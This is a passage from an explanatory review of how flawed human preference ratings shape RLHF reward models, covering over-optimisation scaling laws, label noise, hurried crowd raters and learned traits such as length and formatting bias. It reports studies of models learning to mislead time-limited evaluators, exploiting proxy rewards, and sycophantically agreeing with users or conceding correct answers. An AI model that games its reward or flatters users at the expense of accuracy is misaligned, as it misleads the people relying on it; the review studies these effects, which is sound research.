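The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β (unrelated to the penalty β above) sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. With best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance it is back where it started, and beyond that the answers are worse than they would be without optimisation. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. β was smaller for larger proxies and generally for those with more training data, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons had learned almost nothing.

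Random error in the proxy's scores can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Then

expected gain in true quality = gain in proxy score × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

If true quality and the proxy's error have equal variance, half of every gain in the proxy score is real on average. Quality then rises more slowly than the score, but it never falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton think that when quality does fall, the main cause is answers unlike those in the training data. For example, a proxy might learn to reward longer answers and keep doing so past the point where length helps.

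They also tried the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. It worked much like stopping training early and did not improve quality at a given distance from that model, although they warn that this may depend on their settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with newer and larger models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and they used up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score they could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 600 comparisons to 10,000 brings about as much improvement as going from 10,000 to 280,000. They advise developers to limit how far the model moves from its starting point, and to raise that limit in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

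Both studies leave out raters' systematic errors. In the 2022 experiment the labels were right by definition, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton call its main limitation. If real raters prefer showy answers, a proxy that copied them perfectly would show no over-optimisation by this measure, but the language model would still get worse. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which quality also rose and then fell under methods that skip the reward model and train the language model directly on comparisons.

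### Experiments with corrupted labels

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. They used direct preference optimisation to train T5 models with 770 million parameters, which are small and old by current standards. They treated the labels from an 11-billion-parameter model as correct, and used the same model to measure how often the trained model's outputs beat those of its starting version.

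The researchers corrupted the labels in three ways: flipping them at random, flipping them more often when two answers had similar scores, and adding random noise to the scores before comparing them. All three did about the same damage at the same error rate. Below 30% errors, each extra 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the next 10 lowered it by 20 to 30. The factor 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate, may explain the difference, because raising e from 10% to 20% removes a quarter of the remaining lead, while raising it from 40% to 50% removes all of it. At 45% errors the trained models still beat their starting versions more than half the time, but at 50% they did not.

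Newer experiments also find that reward models can tolerate a lot of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B and trained on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings. When half the labels were arbitrary, the models scored 76% and 63% on two standard tests of reward models, a moderate loss. When all the labels were arbitrary, they scored 53% and 45%, close to guessing. In the study by Aouad and colleagues, random error changed 33.6% of the labels. As the amount of data grew, the best achievable quality still followed roughly the same curve, though the fit was a little looser and the errors may still have lowered quality.

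*Beyond Binary Preferences* also covers a systematic error, a consistent shift in how raters use the scale. This error made almost no difference, but it is a mild one, because raters who misuse a scale consistently can still favour the right answer. None of these experiments included a large group of raters who, like the skimmers in the example above, favoured the same kind of worse answer.

### What cleaning and robust training can repair

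Experiments suggest that large preference datasets and training methods that tolerate bad labels can limit the effect of random rating errors. However, most of these methods use the rest of the dataset to identify bad labels, so they may miss errors that raters make consistently.

Filtering is the simplest method. Gao, Alon and Metzler kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality. This helped when errors were concentrated in pairs of similar quality, even when it removed more than half of the data. It didn't help with labels flipped at random, because those are just as common among pairs with a clear difference. They measured the difference in quality with the gold model's scores, which a real developer doesn't have. Stronger penalties for moving away from the starting model didn't help and sometimes made things worse.

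Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for bad labels in HH-RLHF without a gold model. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different orders, then averaged how much higher the models scored the chosen answer than the rejected one. For about a quarter of the pairs the average was negative, meaning that the models scored the rejected answer higher overall. A reward model trained only on the tenth of the pairs with the lowest averages, or only on the next tenth, did worse than guessing. One trained only on the next fifth learned almost nothing. The two answers in those pairs were often about equally good, such as two short questions asking what sort of running programme the user wanted.

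The researchers then flipped the labels in the lowest fifth, and the reward models improved. As a check, they had GPT-4 judge pairs held out from training. It agreed with the rater on 16% of the 500 lowest-scoring pairs and 96% of the 500 highest-scoring pairs. The low-scoring labels do look wrong, though GPT-4 might have some of the same biases as the raters.

This method would have opposite effects on the two flawed pools. When 60% of the raters click at random, the reward models learn that A is better, and flipping the votes that contradict them turns the 38% for B into votes for A. When 60% skim, the reward models learn that B is better, so the method flips the 44% for A, most of which came from the attentive raters. The worse answer, B, then wins unanimously instead of narrowly.

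The same problem affects estimates of how many labels are wrong. Pan and colleagues used a standard tool for finding mislabelled data, which flagged 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, another dataset of human preferences, but only 4% of HelpSteer. It's unlikely that people chose the wrong answer in nearly half of SHP. The tool can flag a label because the rater made a mistake or had unusual tastes, or because the label is hard to predict. Pan and colleagues also treat each answer separately, so a good answer that lost to a better one may look like an error. The ten reward models cast doubt on only about 25% of the labels in the same HH-RLHF data.

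Pan and colleagues' own method, SelectiveRM, does allow error rates to vary from pair to pair. It matches labelled examples with the reward model's predictions for examples of similar meaning, and gives each match a penalty that rises as the meanings or scores differ more. It has to match only a set fraction of the data, so it can leave out the labels that fit worst. They report that it beats earlier methods on several benchmarks. It can find a careless label surrounded by careful ones, but if most raters make the same mistake on similar prompts, the correct labels will fit worst and the method may leave them out.

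Another approach leaves the labels alone and changes the loss. Write ℓ(g) for the loss when the labelled winner leads by g. A loss is symmetric if ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) always equals the same constant, C. With random flips, the expected loss is

(1 − e)ℓ(g) + eℓ(−g) = (1 − 2e)ℓ(g) + eC

The last term doesn't depend on the reward model, so if e is below one half, the reward model that does best on the noisy labels also does best on the clean ones. The usual logarithmic loss isn't symmetric, because it grows without limit when the model is confidently wrong, so a few flipped labels can have a large influence.

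*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) extends this to labels that flip more often in one direction than the other, whereas some earlier robust methods assumed equal rates. It proves that, under certain conditions, unequal rates are equivalent to equal ones, because a developer can swap the two answers and reverse the label. For example, raters who favour whichever answer comes first might get 10% of labels wrong when the first answer is better and 30% when the second is. Putting the answers in random order makes the error rate 20% whichever answer is better. This removes the bias towards the first answer, but not a bias towards showier answers, which are just as showy in either position.

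Developers could also estimate how reliable each rater is. But if they base the estimate on how well raters agree with one another, and most raters skim the responses, the skimmers will look more reliable than the attentive raters.

A developer can avoid this circularity by collecting a few judgements from people who have time to read properly. In 50 such votes on A and B, about 40 would favour A, whereas the skimming pool's 44% rate would predict 22.

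## Attention: what raters notice when time is short

Developers can partly check whether a rater has read an answer properly by recording how long the rater spent on it, asking a question about its ending, and using a browser log to see whether the rater looked up any claims. Attention here means what these checks measure, which is different from expertise. A novelist who earns a fixed fee per story may skim, while an amateur with a free afternoon may read every line. The novelist may still notice more, because experience teaches people where to look. A study that compares hurried amateurs with unhurried experts can't separate the effects of attention and expertise.

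In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick argued that survey respondents satisfice when a careful answer takes more effort than they want to make. The term comes from the economist Herbert Simon, and it means settling for the first acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. Krosnick expected this to happen more when a question is hard and when people have little ability or motivation to answer it. A rater comparing two long answers might settle for the one with tidier headings, because checking a date in the fourth paragraph takes longer and usually earns the rater no extra money.

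Satisficing can produce both random and systematic error, and experiments with crowd raters have found signs of both.

### Crowd workers and teachers rating the same stories

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared crowd workers with English teachers as raters. The researchers took 200 writing prompts from a Reddit forum, each with a story a user had written in response, and had GPT-2, a language model from 2019, write stories for the same prompts. They cut every story to 150 words or fewer. Raters scored the stories from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, likability and relevance to the prompt. Many of GPT-2's stories strayed from the prompt almost immediately, so the researchers expected the human stories to score higher.

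The crowd workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small fees. Three workers rated each story, earning 20 cents each. The three teachers each rated all 400 stories for $125, or about 31 cents a story. Crowd scores for the human stories appear as ranges because the researchers repeated those ratings on three days with new workers.

| Raters | Coherence, human / GPT-2 | Relevance, human / GPT-2 | Likability, human / GPT-2 |
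|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, one story at a time | 3.92 to 4.11 / 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 / 3.44 | 3.37 to 3.73 / 3.42 |
| Crowd, both stories together | 3.83 / 3.39 | 3.49 / 2.70 | 3.48 / 2.99 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 4.38 / 3.73 | 3.82 / 2.54 | 3.69 / 2.96 |

When crowd workers saw one story at a time, they hardly distinguished the Reddit users' stories from GPT-2's. The teachers easily told them apart on everything except grammar, where GPT-2 was about as good as the Reddit users.

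Many of the crowd workers can't have read the stories. Mechanical Turk's timer overstates working time because people open several tasks at once, so Karpinska and colleagues measured the time between submissions instead. According to the site, one worker spent an average of six minutes per story, but the median time between submissions was 13 seconds, about a quarter of what the fastest teacher took. Finishing a story in 13 seconds would mean reading more than 500 words a minute, about twice the normal rate, and would leave no time to choose four scores.

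The researchers then removed everyone whose median time was under 40 seconds. This removed 42% of the ratings on average, and as much as 72% in one experiment. Stricter entry requirements barely helped. Even among workers with a 99% approval rate and 10,000 approved tasks, the same filter removed 35% of the ratings, probably because the people who post tasks rarely reject bad work. On one of the three days, removing the fast workers raised the coherence score of the human-written stories from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38, but barely changed the stories' relevance score.

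The crowd workers spent longer per story on average than the teachers, so time alone doesn't explain the difference between the two groups. The crowd averaged 135 seconds on human stories and 92 on GPT-2's, while the teachers averaged 70 and 87. The crowd averages aren't very reliable, since some workers finish a batch of tasks, wait, and submit them all together. The teachers slowed down on GPT-2's stories and said afterwards that they had been trying to work out what the author meant. The crowd sped up, though different workers rated the two sets.

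When workers saw both stories for a prompt together, the gap between their scores for human and GPT-2 stories grew to about two thirds of the teachers' gap. These workers had met the same entry requirements as the earlier workers and had no extra training, so much of the earlier failure probably came from having nothing to compare a story with. Most crowd workers rated only one or two stories, while the teachers rated hundreds and reported needing 10 to 20 to settle on how to use the scale. The original comparison therefore gave the teachers an advantage that had little to do with attention or expertise. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) repeated the exercise with three new teachers and shuffled the human and GPT-2 stories together. These teachers also preferred the human stories, again except on grammar, and reported spending at most 90 seconds on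 each story.

The result is mildly reassuring for preference data, because raters normally see the two answers together. But a Reddit user's story and a GPT-2 story differ much more than two answers from the same modern model.

Even careful readers are sometimes inconsistent. Two of the teachers met to go over the 60 ratings on which they had disagreed most, and scored the stories again without seeing their earlier scores. In about a fifth of cases, one of them now disagreed with their own first rating. After talking, they agreed on 80% of the cases, and the remaining disagreements were due to how strict each of them was.

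### What readers look at

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 crowd workers to read five passages each and say whether a person or a machine had written each one, and why. The passages were stories, local news or recipes of a little over 100 words. Half of the workers saw machine text from GPT-2, and the other half saw text from GPT-3. Workers were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3, where random guessing would have given 50%. They were just as confident with GPT-3, and chose "definitely" for about half of the passages.

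The accuracy figure alone is weak evidence about attention, because a careful reader would have done no better if a short GPT-3 passage had nothing wrong with it. The reasons people gave are more useful. Clark and colleagues examined 150 responses from the GPT-3 half and found that 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and tone. Only 25% concerned the passage's content, and the rest were beliefs about what machines can do. One reader was sure that a machine wouldn't understand a pirate who wanted to be at home with his wife and son, but GPT-3 had written that story. Some workers treated spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author, while others treated them as a sign of a machine.

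GPT-3 already wrote fluent English, so the form of a passage was a poor clue to whether a person or a machine had written it. The researchers gave 1,170 new workers one of three kinds of brief training to redirect their attention. Written advice on what to look for raised accuracy to 52%, three practice passages with explained answers raised it to 55%, and practice on pairs of human and machine passages raised it to 53%. After the practice passages, the share of workers' reasons that concerned content doubled to 50%, but this shift hardly improved their accuracy.

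Clark and colleagues also tried asking workers to rewrite a passage to make it sound more human, a task that would have forced them to read closely. Fewer than 30% of workers stayed with it, and the researchers rejected more than half of the submitted work. They concluded that Mechanical Turk was a poor place to run such a task, at least for the pay they offered.

### Confident answers and unchecked facts

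In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied how people judge the quality of a text, as raters for a reward model do. One group of crowd workers, recruited through Prolific, marked 900 texts for ten kinds of error. Another group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using their own criteria. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors and misreporting something in the prompt lowered it much less. A rater can spot a refusal immediately but has to do some research to find a factual error.

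In a second experiment, the researchers had five language models write 1,500 answers. For some answers, the models were given a hidden instruction to sound authoritative or cautious. New workers marked the errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The three researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals.

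| Hidden instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to the crowd | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd missed most of the errors, especially when the answer sounded confident. They reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at about a tenth of that rate in authoritative ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which would explain why they contained fewer errors, but not why the crowd reported more errors in them.

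The researchers' own figures call for some caution. The researchers knew what they were testing, and each percentage is based on about 60 answers at most, because the 300 answers were spread over five kinds of instruction (the other two asked for simple or complex language). The rise from 20.3% to 24.6% is only two or three answers, so the authoritative answers may not have been less accurate than the ordinary ones. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be explained by a few answers.

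These workers passed the usual attention test in the first experiment, which included decoys taken from answers to a different prompt. They scored the decoy lower more than 97% of the time, but a rater can recognise a decoy from its first line or two without checking any facts. Workers also reported more factual errors in the decoys, although appearing under the wrong question doesn't make an answer false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression of an answer early on, and that it influences their later judgements. A confident tone might influence ratings through the same kind of first impression.

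The pay suggests that workers had little time to check each pair of answers. They earned £0.60 for marking the errors in a pair, and the median pay came to over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, a worker in the second experiment had to read a prompt and two answers, do any fact-checking, and answer 14 yes-or-no questions about errors, seven for each answer.

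Agreement between the workers wouldn't have revealed the problem. They agreed fairly well on factual errors in the first experiment, scoring 0.64 on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance.

One finding suggests that having raters mark errors before they give an overall score is an easy partial remedy. Workers who did this gave scores that followed the errors more closely than the scores of people who hadn't been through the checklist. The checklist may have made them read differently, or they may just have wanted their scores to match the boxes they had ticked.

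In the same data, answers that workers found more assertive tended to get higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This may be because good answers sound more assured, but a reward model trained on such scores could still learn to reward an assertive tone. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that evaluators with limited time approved a model's wrong answers more often after RLHF.

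### Fees, time limits and the move to professionals

A fixed fee per item rewards speed:

hourly pay = 3,600 × fee per item / seconds per item

Karpinska and colleagues set their fee at 20 cents per story by assuming that each would take 50 to 55 seconds, which comes to roughly $14 an hour. The worker with a median of 13 seconds was earning about $55 an hour. A worker who spent 90 seconds on each story would have earned $8 an hour.

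Some researchers have explicitly asked raters to skim. *Re3* (2022), a project on generating longer stories, told crowd workers to "quickly read or skim" two stories and answer some questions, and paid $1.50 for about five minutes' work. Others have set a minimum time. *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022) warned workers that it would reject ratings done in under 30 seconds unless the stories were exceptionally short, and asked them to write down the name of the first character mentioned. A correct answer shows that a worker opened the story, but not that they finished it, because the first character's name usually comes near the beginning.

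Workers find ways to cope with low fees. In *The Next Chapter* (2023), a study of storytelling by language models, one Mechanical Turk worker reported that many others install browser plugins to hoard tasks. This is one person's account of what other people do, but it fits the overlapping tasks that Karpinska and colleagues found in their timing data. *The Next Chapter* also ran the same pilot at different times and got quite different results. It found more reliable workers in the evening, US Eastern time, and invited only those workers to the main study.

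Paying raters by the hour, as Stiennon and colleagues did, removes the direct reward for rushing, but it gives companies a reason to set a target for how many items raters complete.

AI laboratories now also buy judgements from professionals such as lawyers, doctors and programmers, whom firms like Mercor and Surge AI recruit for work in their own fields. These raters have more expertise, but they don't necessarily spend longer on each answer, since a client paying more per hour has more reason to limit their time. Expertise doesn't always cost much more, though. In the story experiments, rating 200 stories cost $144 with crowd workers and $187.50 with the teachers, who were used to marking essays.

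The leading laboratories do not publish how long their raters spend on each judgement, and academic papers rarely have. Karpinska and colleagues surveyed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that used Mechanical Turk to judge open-ended text written by machines. Only one reported how long people had actually worked, 35 didn't give the pay, and 14 didn't give the number of raters. Without the time per item and the length of the text, an outsider can't tell whether a preference came from a careful reading or a glance. The problem is at least as great with voters on public leaderboards, who can choose a winner as soon as they like.

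### When the rater uses a language model

A fixed fee also gives people a reason to hand the work to a language model. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers a dollar per summary to summarise medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They trained a detector on summaries from ChatGPT and on summaries that people had written for an earlier version of the task, before ChatGPT existed. The detector flagged between 33% and 46% of the 46 new summaries as machine-written, depending on how strict they made it. The sample was small, so the margin of error on the lower figure runs from 20% to 45%. Keystroke records gave the estimate some support. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the detector classed all five as human at the strict setting.

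A follow-up study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), moved the same task to Prolific a month later. About a third of 168 workers appeared to have used a language model. The researchers then tested ways to prevent this on 720 more workers. With no restrictions, an estimated 27.6% used a language model. This fell to about 16% when the researchers told workers directly not to use one and also made copying difficult, either by showing the abstract as an image or by disabling copy and paste. A gentler request for summaries in the worker's own words had little effect.

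Asking workers afterwards whether they had used ChatGPT was not reliable. In the follow-up, 31 workers revealed that they had used it by finishing implausibly fast or by pasting in leftover text from its web page. Only 11 of them admitted it.

The suspected machine summaries kept 40% of the key terms in the abstract, against 31% for the human ones, so they were no worse by the researchers' measure. But they were much more alike. This is a particular worry for developers who pay for human preferences, because if many raters copy the same model's verdict, its biases become systematic error in data labelled as human judgement.

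Both studies concern writing summaries, however, while choosing between two answers takes only a click. A rater who asks a model to choose avoids the reading but saves no typing. Tasks that require a written explanation are closer to what Veselovsky and colleagues tested. Their figures are also from the summer of 2023, and they expected the estimates to change as the tools and people's habits changed.

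### Guidance and search tools

Developers can instead allow such tools openly and set rules for them. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, raters could consult search engines and language models while comparing answers. They had to use a search engine for tasks that involved checking facts, and for code they had a language model run the program and check that it was correct. The rules forbade leaving the whole decision to a model.

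The team tested how much this helped by having the same raters label three separate sets of comparisons. For one set, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. For another, they also saw guidance that a language model had written for each pair, which described the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a good answer needed, and how to judge it. For the third, they followed the full protocol, which added the tools and detailed rules for different kinds of task. The team then trained a reward model on each set and averaged each model's scores on standard tests.

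| What the raters had | Average score of the reward model |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting data only) | 71.0 |
| Conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| The same, with written guidance | 72.1 |
| Full protocol, with search and other tools | 74.2 |

Before the raters worked on the three sets, reward models trained on them differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain of 0.4 may only reflect differences between the sets. The further 0.7 from the written guidance is only slightly larger than that margin. The last step added 2.1 points, which such differences are unlikely to explain. These results still come from a single test in one round of an eight-round process.

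The gain can't all be credited to search, because the full protocol added several things at once. Some of it may come from the language models that raters consulted. In a related test, the team had language models clean the data without human help, and the score rose by only 0.1, compared with 2.3 for human work. This makes it less likely that the raters were simply repeating a model's answers, although a model may be more useful to someone asking it a specific question than on its own.

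The comparison also leaves out how long raters spent under each condition. Looking up a claim takes time, so the raters with tools probably spent longer on each pair, and some of the benefit may have come from the extra time. The team could have checked this by giving another group the same amount of time but no tools.

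## Traits that models learn from raters' preferences

A rater in a hurry can quickly see that an answer is long, neatly formatted or agreeable. If raters favour these features, a reward model can learn to score them highly, and a language model trained on those scores can learn to produce more of them. Each step needs its own evidence, because a chatbot may have learned to write long answers from long demonstrations instead, and a slight bias among raters may have no visible effect on the finished model. Most studies cover only some of these steps.

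### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced the role of answer length through the whole training process, using three datasets and Llama-7B, a small model from that year. In WebGPT, human raters compared answers to open questions. Stack's preferences came from upvotes on a technical forum. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, for example after being told to make one of them unhelpful.

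| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and the reward model's score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before and after reinforcement learning, in tokens | 100 / 230 | 203 / 257 | 59 / 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward that length does not explain | 2% | 53% | 27% |

WebGPT's raters only slightly preferred longer answers, but the reward model's scores followed length closely. During training, the model's confidence stayed low on most comparisons, and the longer answer had won most of those it predicted confidently. When it was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on WebGPT comparisons balanced so that length didn't predict the winner. Accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so a model of this size had learned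 little from the raters except length.

For the last row of the table, the researchers grouped answers of similar length and compared scores before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within the groups, about 2% of the overall gain. The 2% figure is a little unreliable because the trained model's answers were so much longer that few groups contained answers from both before and after training. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more and the share rose to 15%.

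The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

On WebGPT, the model trained with the length formula beat the starting model 56% of the time in the judgement of a panel of simulated raters built on OpenAI's models, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On the other two datasets, the length formula did slightly better than the learned reward model. The simulated raters responded to more than length. The length formula produced WebGPT answers averaging 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model raised the average to 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

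### Lists, bold text and emoji

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examined nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The winning answers averaged 192 words, compared with 160 for the losing ones, and contained more bold text, lists and exclamation marks. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of formatting, because stronger models may also format their answers more.

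To isolate the effect of each formatting feature, the researchers took answers that contained the feature and made a copy of each without it. Several automatic judges then chose between the two versions, with 200 pairs for each feature. A judge with no bias for or against formatting would choose the formatted version about half the time. The last three judges in the table are reward models based on Llama-3-8B.

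| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |

All four favoured bold text, but they differed widely on emoji. Arena users didn't favour emoji either, so GPT-4 is a poor stand-in for people on this trait. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases, favours lists more strongly than FsfairX does.

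A reward model can learn a preference for bold text or lists from very little data. In one experiment, researchers started with 71,600 comparisons labelled by GPT-4 and removed the answers that contained the feature they were testing. They then added pairs of answers that were identical except that the preferred one had bold text. About 500 such pairs, or 0.7% of the data, raised the reward model's preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. The same share of list pairs raised its preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%.

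Language models trained with these reward models used more bold text and lists. The effect was larger when the model kept writing new answers for the reward model to score. One round of this on 20,000 prompts had about as much effect as training once on answers to all 60,000, and later rounds increased the effect. The experiment shows how easily a formatting preference spreads from the data to the finished model. Because the researchers added the preference to the data themselves, it doesn't show how much of a real chatbot's formatting comes from its raters.

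### Sycophancy

A sycophantic model agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. The accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 fell by up to 27% when a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer.

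To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which agreed more with the user's views. The researchers then fitted this formula to the raters' choices:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

Each φ stands for one feature and is 1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight that raters seem to put on that feature. The formula predicted 71.3% of the choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most influential features, though not always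 the top one, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

In Anthropic's early data collection, the same person talked with the model and then chose between its answers, so an answer that agreed with the user also agreed with the rater. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with inspiring the question of whether someone other than the prompt's author should judge the answers, to avoid rewarding sycophancy.

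In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. Crowd workers who had not written the prompts chose between an answer that persuasively agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The workers couldn't look anything up, and neither answer flattered them, so their mistakes probably reflect how convincing the false answers were.

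The reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on human judgements, had a similar weakness. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it did the reverse 45% of the time. It scored the sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time, though that comparison is less fair because the unexplained correction gave the reader much less information. The sycophantic answers were also unusually strong, because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts.

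Optimising for the reward model's scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user claimed to like and to repeat users' mistakes about who had written a poem. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated fewer mistakes about poets and agreed less often with wrong answers to factual questions. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

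Newer measurements also suggest that sycophancy has a source before preference training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions of open models from five families, covering each available stage of training. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, while every post-trained version sometimes did. When the objection named an alternative answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

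Some of the saved versions had finished training on demonstrations but had not yet been trained on preferences, so preference comparisons can't be the only cause. The demonstrations may also teach a model to give in, especially if an existing assistant wrote them. Earlier studies had found sycophancy even in models without post-training. Yao and colleagues conclude that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins.

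### Familiar phrasing

A chatbot given the same request for a joke many times may keep repeating a few jokes. Researchers call this narrowing of a model's output mode collapse. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of it to typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge easily read text as more truthful.

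The researchers represent the bias by adding a term to the reward:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model writes it, and α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. (The full version also has a noise term.) Putting this reward into the formula for the best possible model under RLHF gives

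new probability ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ × exp(r_true / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If α is above zero, γ is above one, and training makes already likely answers more likely at the expense of the rest. Suppose two jokes are equally funny, but the starting model is 3 times as likely to tell the first as the second. If α equals β, γ is 2 and the trained model is 9 times as likely to tell the first. If α is twice β, γ is 3 and the trained model is 27 times as likely to tell it.

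To measure α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. They used two models without post-training, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, to estimate how predictable each answer was. Raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a margin of 0.07.

Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clumsy or confusing answer is also less predictable, and raters have good reason to mark it down. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that text chosen for being improbable is often defective, and cites earlier work in which quality fell at both extremes of predictability.

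The measured α also can't go directly into the formula, because Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured average predictability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, an α of 0.57 becomes about 0.003, which gives a γ of only about 1.03 when β is 0.1. Taken at face value, the measured bias would narrow a model's output much less than in the joke example.

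Evidence from finished models is less direct. The researchers asked models for five answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer at a time. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two thirds of the model's diversity before post-training. Post-trained models evidently keep much of their variety, but restoring it with a prompt doesn't show why it disappeared. The probabilities may not be essential. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested a similar prompt on questions with many possible answers and found that simply asking for all the answers worked about as well. On one set of questions, with up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request reached 93% coverage and a version with probabilities reached 87%.

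Two papers from September 2026 complicate the explanation further. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* reports that post-training made models' writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable writing when they acted as judges. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that training on demonstrations can leave a model's output either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. It acknowledges that preference training has reduced diversity in other studies.

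### Favourite words

After ChatGPT appeared, researchers noticed a sudden rise in the use of words such as "delve" and "intricate" in scientific papers. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether human feedback might explain this. They had two versions of Llama 3.2-3B, one from before post-training and one from after, continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020.

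The post-trained version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, up from 0.6 in the earlier version, and the verb "underscore" 124.9 times, up from 4.3. It used 814 words significantly more often than the earlier version did, and all but one of them were also more common in its text than in the real second halves of the abstracts. Although the comparison covers all of post-training, including demonstrations and safety training, Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause because they know of no evidence that the other stages lead to overused words.

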